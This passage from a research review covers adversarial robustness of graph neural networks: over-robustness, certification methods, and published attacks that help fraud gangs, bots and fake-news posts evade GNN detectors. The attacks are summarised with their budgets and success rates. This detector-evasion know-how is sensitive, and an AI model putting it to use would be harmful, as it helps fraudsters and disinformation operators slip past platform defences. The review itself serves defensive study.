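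Ngo and colleagues conclude that most attacks are too slow to be practical on real networks. This is a fair criticism of the algorithms, but the time limit reflects the demands of a benchmark, which has to attack many targets repeatedly. Nettack took about 21 minutes to find one change for one target on the large graph. Fifty targets would take more than 17 hours, and repeating the attacks for every budget and run would take much longer. A fraudster who had the graph and cared about only one account could easily wait 21 minutes.

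PR-BCD reached only 39% with five changes, compared with 92% on a graph of this size in Geisler and colleagues' experiments. Their attacker had the real model's weights and a budget that grew with the target's degree (100 changes for a paper with 400 links). These two advantages probably explain most of the difference.

### Has the node's true class changed?

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that a node's original label is still correct after the attack. With images, a person can check this assumption by looking. If a slightly altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, a model that labels it a dog is wrong. Nobody can check a large graph this way, and a few edges may be most of the information it contains about a node.

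Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, a separate paper from Gosch's work on adversarial training, make the assumption explicit. They compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, which stands for the right answer given the data. Let $G$ be the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one. For a given node, the altered graph is an adversarial example if

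$$f(G)=g(G),\qquad g(G')=g(G),\qquad f(G')\neq g(G)$$

The model was right at first, the right answer has stayed the same, and the model has changed its prediction. The altered graph is an over-robust example if

$$f(G)=g(G),\qquad g(G')\neq g(G),\qquad f(G')=g(G)$$

Here the right answer has changed but the model has kept its old prediction, which an ordinary robustness test would count as a success. For example, a classifier that gives every node the same label cannot be made to change its predictions by any attack, but it fails whenever the right answer changes.

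#### A graph where the right answer is known

These definitions require a reference classifier. Gosch and colleagues get one by generating artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, whose probabilities are known. Each of the 1,000 nodes belongs to one of two classes, with equal probability. Its 21 features come from a normal distribution centered on its class mean. Two nodes are linked with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.15\%$ if they don't. These values give each node about as many same-class and different-class links as a node has in Cora.

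The features are more or less informative depending on $K$, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. Because we know how the data are generated, we can calculate which class is more likely for any node. The Bayes classifier always picks that class. It serves as the reference because no classifier can be more accurate on average.

The effect of an edge follows from the two probabilities. A neighbour from one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about

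$$\frac{p}{q}=\frac{0.63}{0.15}=4.2$$

If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, the odds that it belongs to its original class, ignoring its features, are $4.2^{3-1}$, or about 18 to 1. Two new links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class more likely. Nettack's original budget is the node's degree plus two, so the attacker could add six such links, which would make the odds about 311 to 1 against the original class.

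Features can outweigh these links if they are informative enough. When a node's features match its class average, they multiply the odds by only about 1.6 for $K=1$, but by about 270,000 for $K=5$.

Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 new nodes, one at a time, to each of ten such graphs for every value of $K$. They linked each new node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The first two percentage columns show that classifier's accuracy on clean data, and the others show the share of nodes whose most likely class changed.

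| $K$ | Accuracy, features only (%) | Accuracy, features and edges (%) | Changed by 1 edge (%) | Changed by 3 edges (%) | Changed by degree plus 2 edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 14.3 | 58.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, a budget of a node's degree plus two was enough to change the most likely class of 99.4% of nodes. Nettack used the same budget in the best-known result from 2018, which left a GCN with 1% accuracy on the targeted Cora-ML nodes. If Cora-ML resembled these artificial graphs and the attacker used the whole budget, an ideal classifier could also have changed its prediction for many of those targets.

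The objection is much weaker against tests that change one edge. A single edge changed the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes at $K=1$, and of 14.3% when the features were almost useless. Both figures are far below the 80% of Cora papers whose label one edge could change, and well below the 26% to 32% in the benchmark. So semantic change probably does not explain most one-edge failures, though it could explain much of the damage from changing five edges.

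Nettack's check on the degree distribution does not prevent such changes. Gosch and colleagues show this by exchanging end points between an edge that joins two nodes of one class and an edge that joins two nodes of another. Both edges then connect the two classes, but every node keeps its degree. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing the degree distribution.

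#### Models that do not change when they should

The same artificial graphs also contained many true adversarial examples, so the models were too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. To measure the second problem, Gosch and colleagues calculated

$$R^{over}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

$R(f)$ is the number of edge changes a model withstands, divided by the node's degree and averaged over nodes. $R(f,g)$ counts only the changes that leave the node's correct class the same. If a model withstands changes equal to 100% of a node's degree, but the correct class stays the same only up to 70%, then $R^{over}$ is 0.3.

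A deliberately weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. Under this attack, with $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Under Nettack, which chooses more damaging neighbours, the figure was 11.4%. All the GNNs tested showed significant over-robustness.

Their remedy is label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges:

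$$F^{t}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}\,F^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,Y$$

$F^t$ contains each node's class scores after $t$ rounds, and $D$ contains the node degrees. $Y$ contains the known labels, and the GNN's predictions for nodes without one. In each round, the method mixes the scores of each node's neighbours and adds $Y$ back in.

Adding label propagation reduced the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering its accuracy on clean data, and often made the model more resistant to true adversarial examples. A plausible reason is that a GCN uses only the new neighbours' features, which resemble the target's, while label propagation also uses their labels. Gosch and colleagues suggest this could help when an attacker takes over an honest user's account and tries to go unnoticed. The account's old features still look innocent, but its new contacts may include known offenders.

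The conditions in this experiment favoured the remedy, because every node in the original graph had a known label. In the standard Cora task, only 140 of 2,708 papers have known labels, so there are far fewer to propagate.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict under these definitions when a model labels one newly added node. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate possible, and it has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples because both are defined relative to it. The proof doesn't show that an ordinary GNN can learn to match the Bayes classifier.

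#### From artificial graphs to real ones

No one has an equivalent reference classifier for Cora or for a payment network, so we can't assume the percentages above apply to them. The artificial graphs have two classes, so every neighbour from the other class pushes the node towards the same wrong answer. In a graph with seven classes, the attacker would have to choose neighbours from a single wrong class to get this effect. The recipe also draws each edge independently and doesn't produce the few very well-connected nodes found in many real networks. Gosch and colleagues also tested a second type of artificial graph that does have them.

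The result depends most on $K$, which controls how informative a node's features are about its class. If the text of a paper or the history of an account nearly determines its class, rewiring its edges rarely changes the correct label. When the features are only weakly informative, changing a few edges can change the correct label.

Cora-ML provides indirect evidence. Under a version of the weak attack in which all the new neighbours belonged to a single wrong class, a GCN kept its prediction for most test nodes even after the number of changes reached several times the node's degree. Half of the nodes with one edge withstood more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the quarter of predictions that were hardest to change, but they can't confirm it without knowing the right answers. By contrast, the exhaustive test showed that one well-chosen neighbour can be enough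 to change a label in these citation networks.

In fraud detection, the "true class" given by the Bayes classifier can differ from an account's actual class. The Bayes classifier picks the class that would be most likely if the edges had formed honestly, but a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after its owner befriends honest users. If enough false edges mislead even an ideal classifier, the error is not a flaw in the GNN, but the fraud still goes undetected. To catch it, the system's operator would need evidence that the fraudster cannot forge, or a reason to trust some edges more than others.

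## Can a prediction be guaranteed against tampering?

Some models' predictions can be guaranteed against some kinds of tampering. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction. Researchers have built certificates for changes to features, edges and training labels. The limits they cover are small, however, and the guarantees are weakest against added edges, which are often the easiest change for a fraudster to make.

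The fraudulent account from the earlier example has a simple certificate. If no score can go below −1, adding any one link cannot change the account's label, but adding two can. This follows from the arithmetic of the mean, without a search through candidate neighbours.

An attack gives an upper bound on a node's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose the best known attack flips a node's predicted label by changing five edges, and a valid certificate guarantees the label against any change to one edge. The smallest number of edge changes that flips the label is then between two and five. A better attack could lower the upper bound, but no attack can flip the label by changing only one edge.

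A certificate proves that a prediction will stay the same, but not that it is correct or should stay the same. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and provably stable.

### Changes to features

The first certificate for GCNs came from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. For a target node $t$ of class $y^*$, they look for the smallest margin over a rival class $y$ that any permitted change to the features could produce:

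$$m^t(y^*,y)=\min_{\tilde X}\left(f^t(\tilde X)_{y^*}-f^t(\tilde X)_{y}\right)$$

Here $f^t$ gives the target's class scores and $\tilde X$ is any feature matrix within the budget, which limits both the total number of changes and the number at each node. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no permitted change can alter the predicted label.

Finding this minimum exactly is usually intractable, because there are too many combinations of features and the ReLU step makes the network's output non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann instead solve an easier problem that gives the attacker more freedom than in reality. They let features take fractional values, and prove that this doesn't loosen the bound. They also relax the ReLU. Suppose a hidden unit's input must lie between −1 and 3 under any permitted change. For an input of 1, a real ReLU outputs exactly 1, but in the relaxed network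 the output can be anything from 1 up to

$$\frac{3\times(1-(-1))}{3-(-1)}=1.5$$

If the margin stays positive even against this stronger attacker, the real attacker cannot succeed. A negative margin is inconclusive, because the stronger attacker's extra freedom may have caused it. Zügner and Günnemann then run the suspected worst features through the real network. If the predicted label changes, they have found a working attack. For some nodes, they can prove neither robustness nor vulnerability.

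In their tests, an attacker could change up to 1% of the possible features at each node. On Cora-ML that is about 29 words per paper, a large change when the average paper contains only about 51 of the listed words. With ordinary training, they could certify only a few nodes, and many others were provably vulnerable even when the attacker could make few changes in total. They then trained the GCN to keep a safe margin under the worst permitted change, aiming for 90% probability on the right class for labelled nodes and 60% on the predicted class for unlabelled ones. This made the GCN up to four times as robust, with little loss of accuracy.

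*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) instead uses abstract interpretation, which follows a region of possible inputs through the network at once. The method can also certify the graph collectively, which matters for global attacks. In a global attack, the attacker has to fool many nodes with a single set of changes, while separate certificates allow for a different worst case at each node.

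### Changes to edges

Edges are harder to handle in a GCN because they affect the mixing in every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, chose a model with only one mixing step. A neural network first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features. The model then takes a weighted average of these scores, using personalised PageRank for the weights. Imagine a walker who follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to the target. The weight $\pi_v$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $v$, and the target's margin over class $c$ is

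$$\sum_v \pi_v\left(H_{v,y^*}-H_{v,c}\right)$$

Edges affect only the weights, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes whose scores favour the wrong class. When the budget limits the changes at each node, a simple procedure finds the worst graph. It starts from any set of changes, calculates how much each possible change would help the attacker, keeps the best ones at each node, and repeats until nothing improves. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the result is exact, so every node gets either a certificate or a working attack. A limit on total changes across the graph makes the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient exact method is known, so they use a relaxation instead.

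The owner can also specify which edges an attacker cannot change. This would suit a company like Weixin Pay, whose platform itself records the edges between users and risk events.

In the tests, the attacker's budget at each node depended on the node's degree. If a node had $d$ edges, the attacker could change up to $\max(d-11+s,\,0)$ of them, where $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s=10$, the attacker could change three edges of a node with four. At $s=5$, the attacker could change none at a node with six or fewer, so a high certified share at low strengths would be weak evidence that poorly connected nodes are robust.

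More nodes were certifiable when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. Nodes were easiest to certify when most of the nodes within two steps belonged to their own class. This is discouraging for fraud detection, because fraudulent accounts tend to have low homophily. Lowering $\alpha$ to give more weight to the target's own features significantly increased robustness and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training against edge removals raised the share of certified nodes by around 13%, and the F1 score on Citeseer rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training loss.

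These guarantees do not apply to an ordinary GCN. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) presents RobLight, a solver that checks edge additions and deletions for several kinds of message-passing network. The paper's tests used hidden layers with 32 units and allowed up to 300 seconds per node. At that limit, checking every paper in Cora one at a time could take more than nine days.

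### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. The owner makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies the node in each copy, and takes the most common answer as the prediction. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, a few deliberate edits to the graph cannot change the prediction.

Earlier versions of this technique for yes-or-no data changed every entry with the same probability, which does not work for sparse graphs. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of Cora-ML, a graph with 2,810 nodes. Changing 1% of the entries in its adjacency matrix would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, while the average node has only about six real edges. Lowering the probability for every entry would add fewer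 edges, but it would also shrink the guarantee, which grows with the amount of noise.

They solve this by using separate rates for deleting existing edges and adding new ones. In one test, they deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability 0.00002. On Cora-ML, this deletes about 3,200 of the 7,981 edges but adds only about 80.

#### From a vote to a guarantee

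The calculation is simplest if the owner only deletes edges. Suppose the owner of the fraud detector deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the account comes out as fraudulent in 90% of the copies. An attacker then links the account to an innocent-looking one. In 80% of the new copies, random deletion removes the false link, leaving a copy that could equally have come from the clean graph. The detector labels the account fraudulent in 90% of those copies. Even if it says "legitimate" in every other copy, the share of fraudulent votes is at least

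$$0.8\times0.9=0.72$$

For $r$ added links, the guarantee holds as long as

$$0.9\times0.8^{r}>0.5$$

The left side is 0.576 for two added links and 0.461 for three. The label is therefore guaranteed not to change if an attacker adds any two links anywhere in the graph, but there is no guarantee for three.

More deletions than additions are safe. If the attacker deletes $r$ links, the new copies match those clean copies in which random deletion had already removed the same links, a fraction $0.8^r$ of the total. In the worst case, all of the dissenting 10% are in that fraction, so the share of fraudulent votes is at least

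$$1-\frac{0.1}{0.8^{r}}$$

This is 0.52 for seven deleted links and 0.40 for eight, so the guarantee covers seven.

The guarantee against deletions also helps when an attacker has already added links. The owner then sees the altered graph, and deleting the false links would restore the clean one. If 90% of copies of the altered graph agree on a label, up to seven false links cannot be responsible for it, because the label would be the same without them. Bojchevski and colleagues argue that this is the guarantee to aim for in many applications, since attackers can usually add links more easily than remove them. However, the guarantee depends on a decisive vote after the attack, and an attacker may be able to make the vote close.

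The owner can only estimate the vote share from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the 90% drops to about 88% after allowing for sampling error, which is still enough to guarantee the prediction against two added links. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and a 99% confidence level. Certifying all the Cora-ML test nodes took less than 25 minutes.

#### What smoothing covers in practice

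The next table shows the average number of feature changes per node that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN. When a node is a paper, a feature change means adding or deleting a word.

| Chance of deleting a feature (%) | Chance of adding a feature (%) | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80 | 1 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
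| 80 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Using separate rates helped a lot, and in their feature tests on Cora-ML the choice of rates changed clean accuracy by at most 2%. Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph's structure.

The worked example shows why added edges are difficult to guard against. With a deletion rate of 0.8, even a unanimous vote covers only three added links, because $0.8^4$ is about 0.41. To cover ten, the owner would need a deletion rate above 0.93. An account with four edges would then keep an average of about a quarter of an edge per copy, so the classifier would rely almost entirely on the account's own features, as a multilayer perceptron does.

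The guarantee from smoothing is also conservative. The calculation assumes that the classifier assigns the wrong class to every copy containing a false link, which a real classifier may not do. Flipping the label could therefore take many more links than the certified number.

### Guarantees for poisoned training data

The certificates so far assume the model's weights are fixed, so they only cover evasion. A certificate against poisoning has to account for every set of weights that training on altered data could produce.

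One way to guarantee predictions uses the neural tangent kernel, a fixed table of similarities that describes how an infinitely wide neural network learns. Gosch, Sabanayagam and others used it to certify models against poisoned features, and Sabanayagam and others extended the method to poisoned labels. The kernel replaces the training process with equations, so a solver can treat the attacker's choice and the resulting training as a single problem. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, point out that both certificates apply only to infinitely wide networks. The label version can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels, too few for any of the datasets in that paper.

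Their alternative splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A rule based on the nodes' features assigns every label or edge to one part, so altering one label can change only one classifier's vote. Suppose 81 classifiers vote on an account, with 51 for "fraudulent" and 30 for "legitimate". Ten altered labels can switch at most ten votes, which leaves 41 against 40. An eleventh altered label could reverse the result. Unlike the guarantee from smoothing, this one does not depend on random sampling.

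Using more classifiers can give a larger guarantee, but it leaves each with less data. When Gosch and colleagues divided the Cora-ML labels among 80 GCNs, accuracy on clean data fell to about 40%, from 78.77% for a single GCN. When they divided the edges among more than 50 parts, almost no connections remained within each part. PGNNCert, a voting scheme from 2025, has the same problem, and in their tests with 60 parts its certified accuracy against edge changes was below that of a perceptron on every dataset.

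Within each part of the graph, ST-GPA spreads the few known labels along the edges, trains a GNN on the result, and treats the most confident predictions as extra labels. It can also add artificial edges between nodes that the part's own model confidently puts in the same class. No data pass between parts, so the guarantee still holds.

This raised clean accuracy to around 80% when the labels were divided and 76% when the edges were divided. In a two-class version of Cora-ML, the method correctly classified and certified 66.5% of test nodes when up to 5% of the labels could be wrong, and 36.2% when up to 10% could be wrong. The kernel method scored 68.7% and 32.6% at the same two limits.

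The result for edges is at best a small improvement over a perceptron, which scores 74.02% on Cora-ML and 73.09% on Pubmed however the edges are changed. ST-GPA is only two or three points better before any attack, and its certified accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. It also relies on homophily. In artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. Protecting labels and edges together was harder still, and on the smaller graphs there was hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or edge.

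Gosch and colleagues also attacked their 800-classifier model with edges chosen to poison a single GCN, and the model's accuracy barely changed. This does not show that its true robustness is far above the certified level, because attacks designed for one model often fail on another. Nobody has yet designed a poisoning attack for this kind of vote. Such an attack would have to account for how the method divides the edges.

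### How the budgets compare with a real attack

The table compares the guarantees. For the voting schemes, the budget shown is the largest the voting rule can certify, which is half the number of classifiers. Most nodes have a smaller guarantee or none.

| Method | Tampering covered | Budget | Clean accuracy | Largest graph tested (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | Features, after training | Up to 1% of features per node, plus a limit on the total | Minimal loss | 19,717 |
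| PageRank | Edges, after training | Depends on degree | Slight gain on Citeseer | 19,717 |
| Smoothing | Features or edges, after training | On average, about 5 added or 13 deleted features | Varied by at most 2% in feature tests | 19,717 |
| Voting over labels | Labels, before training | At most 40 labels with 80 classifiers | Around 80% | 169,343 |
| Voting over edges | Edges, before training | At most 400 edges with 800 classifiers | Around 76% | 19,717 |

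Four hundred edges is about 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, similar to the budgets in many global attacks, but only a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote would be safe against that many changes. The feature budgets are small for a spammer, who can rewrite an entire profile. The largest graph in the table has fewer than 170,000 nodes, compared with about 900 million in Snapchat's. Smoothing could handle larger graphs more easily than the table suggests, because the final calculation does not depend on the graph's size, but the owner still has to run the classifier on many altered copies of the graph.

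The biggest gap is new accounts, because most of these certificates assume a fixed set of nodes. Deletion-only smoothing can cover new accounts if a node with no edges has no effect on the others, as in a GCN. Once random deletion has removed every link between the new accounts and the old ones, the new accounts' features can't affect predictions for the old ones, so the guarantee depends on the number of those links. To cover ten new accounts with five links each, the owner would have to delete each edge with a probability of more than 0.986, which would also remove nearly all the genuine links.

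Other researchers have used smoothing to build certificates specifically for injected nodes. Gosch and colleagues describe these certificates as probabilistic. Their own voting scheme doesn't cover injected nodes, because it divides the edges among its classifiers but gives every classifier all the nodes, so a single new account could influence every vote.

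## Have attacks worked on models for fraud, social networks and recommendation?

Many attacks have worked on models that look for fake reviews, false insurance claims, fake accounts and fake news, but the damage varied widely. One attack made a fraud detector miss nearly nine in ten fake news articles but hardly affected the same detector on insurance claims. The experiments used recorded data, not live services, and they often let the attacker see far more of the graph than a real fraudster would.

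### Gangs of fraudsters

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups of fraudsters who try to make a detector treat their fraud as legitimate. They used three graphs, the first of which has 16,488 news articles as nodes and joins two articles with an edge if several of the same Twitter users shared both. The second contains 45,900 reviews, and the third contains 122,792 medical insurance claims from an anonymous company. A "gang" is a set of fraudulent nodes that seem to belong together, such as fake articles that one user tweeted or fake reviews of one product from the same month.

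Their attack, MonTi, injects new nodes near a gang. Most earlier injection methods added nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links. MonTi designs all the new nodes together, so it can match their features to their links and give some nodes many more links than others. It looks for the additions that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\left(s_{t,\text{fraud}}-s_{t,\text{benign}},\,0\right)$$

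where $T$ is the gang and $s$ contains a surrogate model's scores for each node. A node's term falls to zero once the surrogate rates it as benign, so the attack then concentrates on the rest of the gang.

The attacker sees the whole graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and changes the graph only after training. In the main test, the surrogate was an ordinary GCN, and the detectors were three models designed for fraud detection. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select neighbours before pooling, while GAGA pools neighbours in groups based on their known labels. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed, before and after the attack.

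| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48.02 → 88.40 | 55.62 → 89.36 | 21.68 → 41.34 |
| Reviews | 29.79 → 55.59 | 59.13 → 94.21 | 28.00 → 29.63 |
| Insurance claims | 16.42 → 18.63 | 16.17 → 19.78 | 15.68 → 27.25 |

Some of these detectors performed poorly before any attack, such as PC-GNN, which missed more than half of the fraudulent articles and reviews. The percentages also count some articles several times. The news data contain 2,438 gangs, averaging about eight to twelve articles each, but only 3,898 fake articles. An article that many users shared can therefore belong to many gangs and have a large effect on the result.

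GAGA was the safest detector on the news and review graphs but lost the most on the graph of insurance claims. Choi and colleagues suggest that the insurance data were harder to attack partly because the features are discrete, which limits how an attacker can design a fake claim. The news graph also has denser links and larger gangs, which give an attacker more options.

The specialised detectors offered some protection. When the detector on the insurance data was itself a GCN, the attack raised the share of missed fraud from 27.72% to 99.47%. A test on an undefended GCN would have greatly overstated the danger to a company that used CARE-GNN.

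Knowing the type of detector helped the attacker on the insurance claims, where using CARE-GNN as the surrogate raised CARE-GNN's misses to 26.80%. On reviews, the same knowledge made the attack much weaker, with 31.92% missed instead of 55.59%. CARE-GNN's selection of neighbours may make it a poor surrogate for a gradient-based attack, as the low-rank approximation did in SVD-GCN. If so, a test that uses the detector as its own surrogate could make it look safer than it is.

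### Could a gang make those changes?

MonTi's attack budgets were large. On the news data, it added an average of 52 fake articles and 2,356 links per gang, even though gangs in the test data averaged fewer than 12 articles. On the insurance data, it added about 19 claims and 130 links to help hide gangs that averaged between three and six claims.

Larger gangs evaded detection more successfully. Choi and colleagues measured a gang's size as the number of its nodes plus their direct neighbours. For news gangs of size ten or less, the attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48.04% to 58.69%. For those above 1,000, the rate rose from 55.00% to 98.70%. They conclude that large gangs are a particular threat to GNNs. But they gave the smallest gangs a budget of one fake node each and the largest at least 50, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of a bigger budget.

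It is also unclear whether anyone could write the fake articles. The model represents each article by 768 numbers, its features, and MonTi may choose any values within the range found in the real data without checking that an actual text would produce them. When Choi and colleagues instead gave the fake articles the features of randomly chosen real ones, CARE-GNN still missed 78.18% of the gangs' articles, but GAGA missed only 25.70%, compared with 21.68% on the clean graph. GAGA's weakness on this dataset therefore depends largely on features that a fraudster might be unable to create.

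To connect a new article to ten existing ones, a gang would need several accounts to share all of them. Those shares could also create links among the ten existing articles, but MonTi adds only the links chosen for the attack.

The detector's owner might not notice such an attack by checking its overall accuracy. CARE-GNN's error rate on news articles outside the targeted gang was 18.72% before the attack and 18.65% after it.

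### Fake accounts on Twitter

The largest test on a social network involved an older kind of classifier. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked a method called LinLBP, which spreads reputation scores along edges without a neural network. Companies had already used related methods to find malware and fraudulent users. LinLBP gives each account the score

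$$p_u=q_u+w\sum_{v\,\text{linked to}\,u}p_v$$

where $q_u$ is positive for a known fraudulent account, negative for a known normal one and zero for the rest. The method repeats this step until the scores settle, then flags accounts with positive scores.

In the experiments, known fraudsters started at 0.5 and known normal accounts at −0.5, and $w$ was 0.01. An unlabelled account linked to three known fraudsters would score $0.01\times1.5=0.015$ after one step, so the method would flag it. Four new links to known normal accounts would change the score to $0.01\times(1.5-2)=-0.005$, and the account would pass. False links can outweigh genuine ones even though LinLBP adds up the scores of an account's neighbours instead of averaging them.

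The Twitter graph had 21 million users and 265 million edges, each joining two users who followed each other. Wang and Gong labeled 145,183 accounts as fraudulent because Twitter had suspended them. They chose 100 of these as targets and allowed up to 20 edge changes for each. LinLBP caught all the targets on the clean graph but missed 85% to 88% of them after the attack, depending on how they were chosen. After random edge changes, it missed only 1% or 2%.

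Wang and Gong also tested the attack with illustrative costs of 1 for changing a link between two fraudulent accounts, 10 for a link to one of 100 normal accounts that the attacker had hijacked, and 100 for a link to any other normal account. LinLBP still missed 82% to 85% of the targets. For randomly chosen targets, the attack made 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550, so fewer than one in seven changes can have involved a normal account that the attacker had not hijacked. The attack could therefore succeed without persuading many strangers to accept a link.

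In these Twitter tests, the attacker knew the full graph, the training labels and the method's settings. An attacker who knew roughly a fifth of the normal users also did well on Epinions, a network of reviewers with artificial fake accounts, and came close to the results of an attacker who saw everything.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to GNNs. Wang and Gong tested their altered edges on a GCN using a Facebook graph of 4,039 users. They simulated the fake accounts by copying the whole graph and linking the copy to the original. When the targets were a connected group, the GCN missed 5% of them before the attack and 54% after it, while LinLBP missed 94% after it. Nettack, an attack designed for GCNs, made the GCN miss 64% but LinLBP only 22%. The GCN ran out of memory on the Epinions and Twitter graphs, so there is no corresponding figure for fake accounts that were not simulated.

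### Bots with borrowed profiles

Later studies directly targeted GNNs that detect social bots, which are software-controlled accounts. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) proposes adding one new account and linking it to a bot so that the detector misclassifies both. It makes sense to disguise the new account too, because if the platform detected and deleted it, the link protecting the first bot would also disappear. The paper also describes an earlier study in which researchers built their own bots instead of relying on public datasets, and found that an existing detector failed to catch them.

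*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's accounts into three types. Simple automated bots have little personal information and few contacts. "Cyborg" accounts have fuller profiles and actively connect with others. "Evolving" bots imitate real people. The attack creates them with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from data. The model makes a slightly different copy of a real user by adding noise to the user's features and then reconstructing them.

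A separate program controls each type and chooses which links to add. The programs are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if a surrogate detector mislabels the target and −1 if it does not. Yang and colleagues report that the attack made GNN-based detectors perform worse on bot-detection datasets.

The paper's attacker has limited control but very broad knowledge. The paper criticises earlier attacks as unrealistic because bot developers can't access the whole network, but its own attacker can see all posts, profile data and friendships, along with some users' labels. The attack also adds links from its bots to target accounts without modelling whether those accounts would accept the friendship.

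### Hiding fake news behind honest shares

Some fake-news detectors use a post's text and information about who shared it. If those people usually share accurate news, the detector is more likely to classify the post as genuine.

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, tested graph-based fake news detectors on two sets of Twitter data, one from the political fact-checker Politifact and one from Gossipcop, which checked celebrity news. The graph joins users to the posts they have shared. The attacker controls some existing accounts and can make them share more posts, but can't remove old shares because a platform may keep a record of them.

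Most of the tests used an indirect attack, in which an account that has already shared a fake post goes on to share genuine ones. Without changing the fake post itself, this gives it a neighbour with a better history, and the GNN passes that information to the post in its second round of pooling. As in the bot study, the attacker chose the links using reinforcement learning. The attacker had 170 accounts on Politifact and 1,600 on Gossipcop, and each could add one to five shares, depending on its type.

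The table gives the percentage of targeted fake posts that each model misclassified after random shares and after the optimised attack.

| Model | Politifact, random | Politifact, attack | Gossipcop, random | Gossipcop, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45 | 92 | 28 | 64 |
| GAT | 14 | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 13 | 28 | 25 | 36 |

These figures include any posts that the model would have misclassified without an attack, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the targets those were. The models' overall accuracy was between 80% and 88%, so the random shares are a better baseline than zero. Against that baseline, the attack did a lot of damage to the GCN but much less to the other two models.

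The attacker knew the type of GNN, the whole graph and all the labels. The changes were more realistic than MonTi's, because anyone can share a public post without consent and the attack didn't alter any features. The most influential accounts were those that had shared more than 20 posts, all of them genuine. Wang and colleagues use these accounts to represent paid workers with credible profiles, who would cost more to recruit than bots.

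Widely shared posts were harder to attack, as were high-degree papers in citation graphs. In a test with only the most influential accounts, the attack made the GCN misclassify 30% of Politifact posts with fewer than ten shares but only 6% of those with at least 100. On Gossipcop the figures were 22% and 2%. An attacker would therefore find a false story harder to disguise as it spreads. The attack could still be useful if it got the story past an early check, before most people had shared it.

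The same method can also make genuine news look fake. On Gossipcop, it made the GCN misclassify 89% of the real posts it targeted, compared with 22% for random shares. Someone who wanted a platform to suppress a rival's reporting would have reason to try this.

### What counts as success in a ranking

A common measure of an attack on a recommender is the hit rate, the share of genuine users who see the promoted item near the top of their list:

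$$\mathrm{HR}@K=\frac{\text{number of genuine users with the item in their top } K}{\text{number of genuine users}}$$

Suppose a platform has 100,000 genuine users and a product appears in the top ten for 50 of them. If fake profiles raise that number to 500, the hit rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. The attack has multiplied the product's exposure by ten, but 99.5% of users still don't see it in their top ten. Another attack might move a product from 5,000th place to 11th for every user. This would change the model's output much more, but the top-ten hit rate would stay at zero.

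The count must exclude the attacker's own accounts. A fake profile that clicks on the product will probably be recommended it, so counting that profile would make the attack look successful even if real customers saw no difference. If the attacker wants a rival's product to be recommended less, success is a fall in that product's hit rate.

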